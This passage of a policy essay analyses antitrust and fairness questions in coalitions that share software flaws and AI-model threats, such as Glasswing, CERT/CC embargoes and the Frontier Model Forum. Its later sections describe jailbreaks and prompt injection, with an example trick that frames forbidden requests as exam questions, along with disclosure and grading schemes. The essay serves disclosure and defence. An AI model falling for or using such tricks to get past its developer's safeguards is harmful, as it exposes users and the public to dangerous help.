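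She starts from the premise that Glasswing is joint conduct. The partners agreed to share information and best practices, which she fears could align their behaviour in the market. Sharing technical details of flaws seems to carry little of that risk. She also writes of a "collective decision to exclude" outsiders, but does not identify any vote or veto by the partners. Scorah and Petras (2026), who want workers and watchdogs to have a say too, describe the partners in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* as a "handpicked group" that Anthropic turned to.

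Singh's argument is weak here because Anthropic developed the model, and a single company has far more freedom to choose its customers than a group of competitors has to exclude rivals. The Supreme Court recognised that freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers firms acting alone, but it is aimed at monopolies, and even a monopolist can usually refuse to sell. Anthropic doesn't appear to have a monopoly either. OpenAI launched Daybreak five weeks after Glasswing, and one of its first partners was Oracle, which Singh had listed among the companies missing from Anthropic's coalition.

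Anthropic's contracts with its partners are agreements, so Section 1 applies to them. But courts usually judge contracts between a supplier and its customers under the rule of reason, and in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. Google is harder to classify because it is both a customer of Anthropic and a competitor. If the two agreed to keep Mythos from a third AI company, they would be competitors agreeing to exclude another.

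Singh also argues, correctly, that members gain a lead over their rivals. Google can secure its browser while makers of competing browsers wait, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. Anthropic advertises a "head start" for defenders over attackers, and a firm with that head start is also ahead of competitors without it. Outsiders waited about six months before they could apply for the newest Mythos models. Still, a lead that comes from one seller's choice is normally lawful, just as a phone maker may sell a new handset through one network first.

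Finally, Singh suspects that the security reasons may be a pretext. She notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 as potentially too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm never came. The evidence of danger is much stronger for Anthropic's models, since outside security firms confirmed nearly all the candidate flaws they reviewed. But a real danger explains only why Anthropic limited access, not why CrowdStrike qualified and a smaller competitor didn't. Singh had good reason to complain that the criteria were unclear.

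The public evidence therefore doesn't support her conclusion that the coalition could be illegal per se. A court would more likely use the rule of reason, and it would look closely at who made the decisions.

### Evidence that would strengthen her case

The analysis would change most if partners could veto other firms' membership. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a store got appliance makers and distributors to stop supplying a competing store, or to supply it only on worse terms, and the Supreme Court condemned this as a boycott. If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks together asked Anthropic to turn away smaller security firms, and Anthropic agreed, the arrangement would closely resemble the one in *Klor's*.

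A group can also act through one firm at the centre. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the retailer had organised a boycott of discount warehouse clubs. Toy makers were reluctant to lose the clubs' business, so the retailer assured each one that the other toy makers would also limit sales to the clubs. Similar assurances between Anthropic and its partners would be strong evidence of an agreement among the partners, even if they had never met.

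If Anthropic had promised a security vendor not to give Mythos to the vendor's competitors, that exclusivity clause would raise a different problem. According to the Justice Department's *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department later withdrew, courts consider the nature of the product and the relationship, the share of the market that the deal closes to rivals, and how long the deal lasts. Courts have often accepted exclusive contracts of a year or less, so they would probably uphold a six-month clause covering one vendor. Clauses covering every major vendor in the same market would be much harder to defend.

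Glasswing would most resemble AP if its partners jointly chose who could join. A committee of partners that voted on applicants would be making a group decision, even if Anthropic ran the meetings. Anthropic consulted partners before it expanded the programme, but that falls well short of joint selection, because a firm can ask its customers for advice and then decide for itself.

One part of the public record does help Singh. The partners pushed for the original terms, which kept findings inside the programme and resemble AP's ban on supplying news to non-members. The partners gave a security reason, and Anthropic has since loosened the terms. A plaintiff would need evidence that competing partners wanted those terms to keep fixes from their rivals.

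### Her remedy

Singh proposes that the coalition ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The process could set limits on what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. It could also test whether security requires the restrictions, and prevent the members' best practices from becoming industry standards that keep other firms out. She notes that the department can work quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines.

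One of her suggestions would be difficult to apply. She wants assurance that partners use the model only to make their systems more resilient, and not to improve their commercial products and get ahead. But a browser with fewer flaws is a better commercial product, so Google would do both by repairing Chrome with Mythos. Limiting how long the exclusive access lasts would address the head start more directly.

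A letter would also help some coalitions more than others. Anthropic needs little reassurance about choosing its own customers, but firms that choose their members together face more legal risk, and they have an application process that the department could review.

### The Spectre circle and a paid response team

The companies that knew about Spectre in 2017 look more open to an antitrust challenge than Glasswing in some respects. They included the leading chip makers and the three largest cloud providers, so they had market power. They also had information that outsiders could not buy. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that complained afterwards, had no procedure for requesting notice and could hardly have asked about a flaw that was being kept secret.

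DigitalOcean, Elm's counterpart in that story, would still have trouble proving a boycott. Intel says it decided for itself which customers to tell. DigitalOcean would have needed evidence that its larger competitors had asked Intel to leave it out, and the companies' statements to Congress have revealed none. It is also too late to sue for damages, because plaintiffs normally have four years to do so.

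Akrites is a joint project whose members contribute engineers and pay a fee, so choosing members is more likely to count as a group decision. Forming a separate legal entity would not necessarily change that. In May 2026 the American Antitrust Institute (2026) urged the federal agencies to state in their new guidelines that every collaboration among competitors is joint action, even if the members form a single entity. It also asked them not to bring back safety zones.

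The fee itself is easy to defend if it pays for the work. Akrites' members pay for engineers who check and repair flaws, whereas AP's entry charge compensated members for the arrival of a competitor. If the higher tiers buy a larger say in the team's priorities, few competitors will suffer. They are harder to defend if they buy earlier notice of flaws, because a large firm could then pay for a lead over Elm unrelated to the large firm's contribution to the repair.

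Non-members receive Akrites' fixes through the public projects, so they are in roughly the same position as Pacific, which could still buy supplies after its expulsion. This is a strong defence as long as members do not install the fixes first. If members could patch their own products weeks earlier, a court might ask whether non-members were at a severe disadvantage, a possibility the Supreme Court left open in another footnote to *Northwest*.

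### Designing the rules

A coalition can't remove the risk of a lawsuit, but it can avoid the features that hurt defendants in these cases.

| Decision | Riskier | Safer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members | Firms that compete with the applicant | Staff or outsiders with no competing product | AP's members could obstruct their rivals |
| Criteria | Unwritten, or based on size alone | Published, and tied to fixing flaws or protecting users | A rule unrelated to the purpose suggests a pretext |
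| Refusals | No explanation | Written reasons and a chance to reply | Silver got neither |
| Fees | Set by what members lose to a new competitor | Set by cost, with work accepted instead of money | AP's charge discouraged competitors |
| Early access | Months, or longer for those who pay more | Days, with the same release date for everyone | A short lead does rivals less harm |
| Treatment of outsiders | Members agree not to deal with them | Each member decides for itself | The gas distributors' refusal shut Radiant out |
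| Votes | One kind of firm can outvote everyone else | Users and affected outsiders also have real influence | The Justice Department questioned AMTSO's balance |

Openwall's list for Linux distributions already has most of the safer features, and it can still turn applicants down.

Alder's group has less time to prepare, because it forms around one flaw and may have only days to decide whom to contact. The members could give CERT/CC the list of affected products and let its staff decide which vendors to notify. CERT/CC sells no routers, so it has no commercial reason to leave Elm out. If it decided not to notify Elm early, the members would have a much stronger defense to a boycott claim than if they had made that decision themselves.

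## What fairness asks beyond the law

Suppose Alder's group gives its list of affected products to CERT/CC, and the staff decide not to tell Elm before release day. The group would have a good defence in court, but Elm's customers would still be open to attack for days after Birch's were safe. Antitrust law offers even less to a hospital that uses Elm's routers than it does to Elm, because the hospital doesn't compete with the members and can't complain that they shut out a rival. So an exclusion can be lawful and still unfair, depending on who had the best claim to hear about the flaw first.

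### One flaw, four claims

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free remote-login program for servers, and the flaw lets an attacker take over the server. The program's two volunteer maintainers need 28 days to write a patch. A large cloud company runs the program on 1,000,000 servers and can test and install a patch in 2 days. A small cloud company runs it on 10,000 servers and needs 5 days. A hospital runs it on 500 machines, some with patient records, and needs 10 days. Attackers can build a working attack within hours of the patch's release.

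The simplest rule is to tell only the people who can write the fix. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends telling patch writers early because everyone downstream has to wait for their work. Telling anyone else adds a risk of a leak without speeding up the patch. But the rule doesn't help in the days after the patch is ready, when a hospital needs time to install it and has none. It can also favour large firms, because a large cloud provider can offer engineers to help with the fix and so learn of the flaw, while a small one may have none to spare.

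A rule based on total harm would give early notice of the finished patch to whoever protects the most users. With seven days' notice, the large cloud avoids 2 days of exposure on each of 1,000,000 servers, or 2,000,000 server-days. The hospital avoids 7 days on each of 500 machines, or 3,500 machine-days. Notifying either one adds about the same risk of a leak, so the rule favors the large cloud. Such a rule nearly always picks the largest firm, which gives that firm's customers one more reason to stay. It also treats all machines alike. For the hospital to come first, one of its machines would have to count for more than about 570 cloud servers, and a coordinator has no good way to decide whether it should.

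The opposite approach gives priority to the most exposed, those who would stay vulnerable longest after the release. The large cloud can protect itself in two days, but the hospital needs longer. Fairness to one hospital, however, means telling every hospital in the same position, which makes a leak more likely. In an example from CERT/CC, each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case, so ten parties keep the secret about 99 percent of the time and 1,000 parties about 37 percent. At that rate, 5,000 hospitals would keep it less than 1 percent of the time, and fifty small clouds about 95 percent.

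Telling everyone at once gives nobody a head start. It also guards against the risk that members think an embargo is holding when attackers already know about the flaw. In draft notes, a working group convened by NTIA (2015), a US telecommunications agency, calls this a silent leak and rates it as worse than a public one. In the example, though, immediate publication would tell every attacker about the flaw 28 days before anyone had a patch. Immediate publication makes sense mainly when attackers are already using the flaw and users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off remote logins.

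This table shows how many days each party would be exposed after the flaw becomes public. In every row, the volunteers learn of the flaw on the first day.

| Who else hears, and when | Large cloud | Small cloud | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the patch is released | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Large cloud gets the patch 7 days early | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Small cloud and hospital get the patch 7 days early | 2 | 0 | 3 |
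| Everyone, on the day of the report | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Both clouds get the patch 7 days early, and the public gets a dated warning | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The last row combines the rules. Until there is a patch, only those able to write one are told about the flaw. After that, those who need it are told, as long as the group is small enough to keep a secret. The hospital's group is too large, so the hospital gets a warning with a date but no details. FIRST describes two precedents. OpenSSL announced on 28 April 2016 that it would release fixes for severe flaws on 3 May, and Oracle announces its quarterly patches five days ahead. A hospital can use those days to find the affected machines and schedule staff. The table assumes this takes three of the hospital's ten days.

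Under the combined rule, waiting seven days after the patch is ready gives outsiders another week to rediscover the flaw. At the rate assumed earlier for AI tools, the chance of that is about 5 percent. Everyone bears this risk, including the hospital.

CERT/CC says that coordinators sometimes tell infrastructure providers about a flaw before a fix exists, if those providers can block attacks in the meantime. This helps most when the flaw threatens the systems that distribute the patch. If the large cloud hosts the server everyone downloads the program from, it has a claim to early notice that the small cloud lacks, regardless of how many customers each has. CERT/CC also warns that a coordinator who tells one provider has to be able to explain why it did not tell another.

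### A lead in security and a lead in sales

If only the large cloud hears early, its customers avoid two days of exposure, and it can later advertise that they were safe before the news broke. The advertising advantage probably lasts longer, because the small cloud's servers are safe after five days, but customers who left over those five days may not return.

One way to remove the lead is to forbid members to install the patch before release day, as Openwall does. That makes the two clouds more equal only by leaving a million servers exposed for two days. It doesn't make the small cloud's customers any safer unless early installation would have revealed the flaw. Giving the small cloud early notice too is fairer because it helps protect those customers.

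The lead in sales is easier to limit. The coordinator could give notice only to firms that agree not to use it in marketing. A coordinator with no product is better placed to set this condition, because competitors who agree among themselves not to advertise something create a separate antitrust problem. Customers would, however, lose some true and useful information about which hosts were prepared.

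Members can also come under unfair pressure. According to the NTIA group's notes, vendors that could protect their users sooner wait for the slowest vendor because they fear being left out of the next embargo. Their customers stay at risk for longer so that the vendors can keep their place on the list.

### What volunteers are owed, and what a fee can buy

Nobody pays the two volunteers in the example for writing a fix that protects over a million servers. If the patch takes 80 hours and each volunteer can spare 10 hours a week, they need the 28 days. If the large cloud lends them one full-time engineer, the three work 60 hours a week and could finish in about nine days. Work rarely divides that neatly, but saving even half as many days would help the hospital more than a week's notice would.

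The best justification for charging members is that a fee or a loaned engineer can speed up the repair, which also benefits non-members, and that firms earning money from free software then contribute to its upkeep. But a flat charge is unfair to small firms, since one engineer is 10 percent of a technical staff of ten and 0.01 percent of a staff of 10,000. Coalitions can scale the charge to a firm's size or accept smaller jobs, such as testing patches. Fees that buy earlier notice are harder to defend, both on grounds of fairness and in court, because non-members such as hospitals gain nothing from them and the firm that pays most may need notice least.

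Volunteers who maintain a library have a claim to hear about a flaw in it before any paying member does. Under Athena, members can run a repaired library before its maintainers have the fix. That order is hard to defend unless the maintainers can't be reached. It also seems unfair to hold volunteers to a deadline without offering help, since they have promised nobody anything.

Some help is now available, but it is unevenly distributed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, welcomed Project Glasswing in May for bringing open-source maintainers into this kind of arrangement for the first time. It also listed mid-sized vendors and downstream maintainers among those who did not get the same ability to find flaws.

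Finders are often unpaid too, and treating them badly can lead them to publish a flaw before an embargo begins. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws, alleging that Microsoft had deleted the account used to report them. Microsoft responded by mentioning law enforcement, then said it would not act against people for publishing research. Simpson cites a survey in which 60 percent of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor.

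### Governments that want to hear first

A government can argue that it should hear about flaws early because it protects everyone, including hospitals that no coordinator could notify individually. The objection, as with Spectre, is that many governments also use unpatched flaws for spying.

China's two-day reporting rule has been in force since September 2021. According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, it also requires product makers to tell the upstream supplier immediately, fix the flaw promptly and inform users, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan for failing to fix or report. Those duties would help Elm and its customers. But Binary Defense, a security company, reads the rule as banning researchers from giving details to any foreign organisation except the maker of the affected product. On that reading, a Chinese researcher who found the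 flaw in Alder's router could tell Alder, but not Birch or Cedar unless their own products were known to be affected.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces the reports from the industry ministry to China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the rule a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data. The two-day rule still applies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

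Early reports to a state don't guarantee quick repairs either. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a summary of an essay by the journalist Chang Che, gives figures from the scanning company Censys. A week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its potentially vulnerable services, while China had fixed 4 percent. Many things besides the reporting rule could explain that gap.

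Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in products sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance sets three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Each report goes to one national response team and normally to the EU agency ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but can delay this in exceptional circumstances.

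The rule covers older products and shared parts. If attackers exploit the library in Alder's routers, Alder must report it, and so must Elm once it confirms its own product is affected, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Organisations that support open-source projects will also have to report "once applicable", according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

Security experts opposed an earlier draft. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They wanted firms to report flaws only after a fix was public, and an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks. The Open Source Initiative signed a similar letter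 and complained that the drafters had not consulted open-source projects enough.

The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but, unlike China's rule, applies it only where a malicious actor is using the flaw, so honest research does not trigger it. When attackers already have a flaw, telling governments gives away less, and a government warning could reach Elm when its competitors have kept quiet. The experts' proposed ban on offensive use would not constrain a government that wants the reports only for defence. It would also give companies a better reason to treat the European and Chinese systems differently. Microsoft based its 2025 limits on Chinese security firms on those firms' reporting duty, and European manufacturers now have a similar but narrower duty.

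### Authorities that want the models

In 2026 governments also began asking for access to the AI models that find flaws. ENISA's experience shows that an outsider may have little control over its own access. Soon after the agency reportedly got Mythos in early June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds, and ENISA lost its access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept an earlier preview version. She concluded that access depended on the export rule rather than merit.

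By late June, the US government had reportedly approved restoring some access to Mythos (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access*, 2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners got it. The EU's negotiations for access had taken five months, and ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

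Not all European officials objected to limited access. *Policy Pulse* noted that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre had in April described the restricted release as responsible. ENISA's claim to the model is weaker than a vendor's in one respect, since it can't patch other companies' products, but it can warn many exposed organisations about what attackers will soon be able to do. A rule that excludes every foreigner loses that benefit. It also treats an Irish agency like a firm that must hand its findings to a hostile state, while a fair criterion would distinguish between them.

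Banks also started unequally. In April, Canada's banking regulator emailed bank technology chiefs to warn them about Mythos (Stanciuc 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). Quartz reported that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives to discuss the risk. A warning can prompt a bank to act faster, but JPMorganChase, as a launch partner, could also use the model to search its own code for flaws.

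### Terms that both sides could accept

Critics of these coalitions want outsiders to have a real chance of joining, and defenders want to keep flaws secret long enough to fix them. Four terms would give each side much of what it wants.

A coalition could publish its criteria. For early patches, it might admit any hosting company that serves outside customers, has a public security contact and installed last year's severe patches within ten days. The small cloud would know in January whether it qualified. CERT/CC's *Working with Others* gives an example of a rule that leaves little room for favouritism. If a vendor's policy is to publish within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, members can wait two weeks before telling that vendor. However, fixed criteria shut out deserving applicants who fit no category, as happened when Xen's security team refused the French cybersecurity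 agency, and impostors can use them to learn what to fake.

The coalition could let rejected applicants appeal to a reviewer who sells no competing product. It could also publish, after each embargo, who was told about the flaw and when, since firms can't appeal over a flaw they haven't heard of. Firms in DigitalOcean's position could then compare their treatment with that of their larger rivals. Members would have to pay for the reviewer's time, and they would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

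A neutral coordinator could send the notices, so that no vendor chooses which competitors to tell. Some outcomes could still be unfair. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says a coordinator is almost certain to miss some downstream vendor or to make vendors that are ready wait for the rest. For the flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure it had missed more. The coordinator also needs staff, and AI-found flaws already arrive faster than people can check them. Members would have to fund the coordinator without gaining a say in whom it notifies.

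Finally, the coalition could set an end date in advance for every exclusive advantage. For a finished patch, that might be seven days. For a restricted model, it might be six months, about as long as outsiders waited to apply for Mythos, and the coalition would have to publish its reasons for any extension. Defenders of exclusive access would have to give up the coalition's freedom to decide when wider release is safe, and accept that some people would misuse a model once access widened. Critics would have to accept that members keep a lead until the end date, and that some hospitals will still be testing a patch on the seventh day.

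## Sharing threats to AI models among frontier labs

The coalitions described so far repair ordinary software, even when an AI model finds the flaw. Frontier labs also face flaws in their models. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads the text for its user carries them out. Such flaws can harm the lab as well as endanger the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

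### No shared part and no final patch

Suppose a researcher gets forbidden answers from Lab A's model by presenting her requests as questions on an invented exam. The same wording works on Lab B's model but not on Lab C's. The five router makers were all vulnerable because they shipped the same faulty code, but Labs A and B share no code. Their models probably share the weakness because the labs train on similar text with similar methods. Nobody can look up which models are affected, so the researcher has to test each one.

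Public contests suggest that models from different companies share many weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) cautions that participants in a later contest could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make weaknesses look more widespread than they are.

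The length check in Alder's router removes the flaw for good. A lab can train its model to refuse the exam trick or add a filter that blocks it, but other tricks may still work. In the later contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of attack after a few examples. Both can be right, since a filter can stop a known trick quickly while the model stays open to new ones. Filters can also block harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted when it set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

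Model flaws are easier to handle than router flaws in one respect, because labs don't need to agree on a release date for fixes. That agreement was the riskiest part of the router makers' plan under antitrust law. Labs run their strongest models on their own servers, so a new filter protects every user at once, and attackers can't download the old and new versions to compare them. If Lab A blocks the exam trick on Tuesday, attackers learn little that helps them against Lab B. But an attacker who already uses the trick may switch to Lab B, so Lab A should tell Lab B quickly.

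This advantage disappears with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't add a filter to downloaded copies, and users can cheaply retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests. Nobody has a full list of who has a copy. Even a hosted model can reach people through many products. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website and inside other companies' software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the model, the version and how the user reached it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

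### No common number or scale

A software flaw usually gets a CVE number and a severity score from 0 to 10, on a scale that FIRST maintains. Model flaws have no equivalent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven, and the systems sorted flaws into incompatible categories. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw that affects two labs' models would have to tell each lab separately.

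Labs also grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs have a reason to grade leniently, because a serious jailbreak embarrasses them. After the government's action over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. Assessors can raise the grade but not lower it. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping develop the scale.

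Anthropic's examples show why a jailbreak's severity grade can't be permanent. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Researchers may also struggle to warn several labs about the same jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce information on chemical or biological weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that don't clearly let them tell a second lab. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality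 agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected lab and set a limited embargo. The tool that Longpre and colleagues built is a step in that direction because it can send one report to several developers and to CERT/CC. But CERT/CC usually publishes flaws after 45 days, which would not suit a prompt that yields weapon instructions, because the prompt would remain dangerous as long as any available model still answered it. A clearinghouse could instead keep the prompt secret and publish the flaw's severity and each lab's response time.

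### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest US labs already have a private channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026. Schnabel and Crane point out in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

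In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum had worked on its scope with their technical experts and lawyers for a year, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or *data poisoning* (tampering with what a model learns from)
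- threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to act without supervision

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad ends. The update gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how often members exchange jailbreaks. Felstead noted that the public knows very little about how the sharing works, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

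A startup whose model falls for the exam trick might never hear about it from the Forum, which planned to test sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies. Public contests reach more companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections. Reflection, which develops the Beam model and is not one of the Forum's six members, is co-sponsoring the contest with other labs. Contests can test several companies' products at once, and nobody has to apply to join a group run by competitors.

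### The AI-ISAC that does not yet exist

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked three parts of the government to set up a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A hospital or power company that uses models could then learn of attacks on them, which the Forum's agreement among developers doesn't provide for. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have launched the center by early December.

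Companies can voluntarily report AI incidents to the government. CISA (2025) published a playbook explaining how to do so and which legal protections apply. In July 2026, CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for meetings between government and industry (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The previous framework protected companies from antitrust exposure over what they discussed in its meetings. ANCHOR-CI omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

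The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones. He told a House subcommittee in June that this would be faster because the people involved already trust each other (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The AI-ISAC's slow progress supports his point about speed. But the Forum runs one of the existing channels, and most companies that use AI aren't Forum members.

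### Distillation, seen by one lab and by two

*Distillation* is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Labs often distill their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Meserole warned that the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases it as an open-weight model, criminals can use it too.

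Meserole also testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. That estimate doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese labs' own research, so it can't be used to work out how much of the lead better defences would restore.

A lab trying to catch distillers sees only its own accounts. In a hypothetical example, a company opens 300 accounts at Lab A and 300 at Lab B, using the same payment details at both. Lab A also has 10 million ordinary accounts. Its monitoring flags all 300 of the distiller's accounts and one in every 1,000 ordinary accounts, for a total of 10,300. Only about 3 percent of the flagged accounts belong to the distiller, so blocking them all would mostly punish honest customers.

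Lab B also has 10 million customers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. Even if every ordinary customer uses both labs, both would flag only about 10 of them by chance (10 million × 0.001 × 0.001). Of the 310 accounts that both labs flag, 300, or about 97 percent, belong to the distiller. Comparing lists therefore gives the labs much stronger evidence against an account than either has alone.

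The real gain from comparing lists would be smaller, because companies that test many models may innocently look suspicious to both labs, and a careful distiller would use different details at each lab. Schnabel and Crane cite a proposal by a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that labs share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashes let two labs check whether they received the same question without showing each other the text, but a distiller can defeat the check by changing one word. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Comparing lists would do little against it, because the accounts belong to ordinary users.

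*Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (Roya News, April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working through the Forum to detect distillation. Meserole's testimony to Congress two months later suggests that the work went slowly. He said antitrust law had made members take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", as Schnabel and Crane report.

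Labs face more antitrust risk when they coordinate countermeasures than when they cooperate on detection. If two labs agree to ban a suspected distiller that sells its own models, they are jointly refusing to supply a competitor, which can be a group boycott. If they agree to limit how many answers each customer can buy, they are restraining output. It is safer to share the evidence and let each lab decide alone whom to block.

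Suspicion could also fall on US companies. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes distillation as common practice and notes that Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. A pool run by the largest labs might therefore expose a smaller US competitor, which would have good reason to doubt that the labs were neutral. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that some measures against distillation could backfire by making US companies less competitive. She favoured sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, both of which also work against other threats.

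### How much the 2015 Act covers

The 2015 Act covers sharing to defend computer systems and their data. That fits conventional attacks on a lab well, but many of the dangers from AI models are to people outside the system. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Courts don't seem to have applied the Act to AI models yet, so these readings are tentative.

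| What one lab tells another | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that make a model leak a user's files | Probably | They threaten the security of the user's data |
| Network addresses of people trying to steal a model | Probably | They identify an attack on the lab's systems |
| Details of fake accounts collecting answers | Unclear | The accounts may only break the terms of service |
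| A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions | Unclear | It defeats a safeguard but may leave the system and its data unharmed |
| Test results showing that a model can help design a weapon | Probably not | An ability is not a security vulnerability |
| Names of large customers | No | The Act excludes customer lists |
| A plan to ban a suspected distiller together | No | The Act does not permit boycotts |

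Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some research sharing among labs, but recommends an express exemption. Schnabel and Crane think the Act doesn't cover the new risks. The table supports a position between the two. Of the categories in the Forum's agreement, the Act probably covers part of the second (threats) and perhaps some of the first, but it covers hardly any of the third (dangerous capabilities).

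Sharing outside the Act can still be legal, as with the router flaw, because a description of the exam trick doesn't help Lab B set prices. But the labs would have no quick way to end a lawsuit over the sharing.

### Lawyers or rivalry

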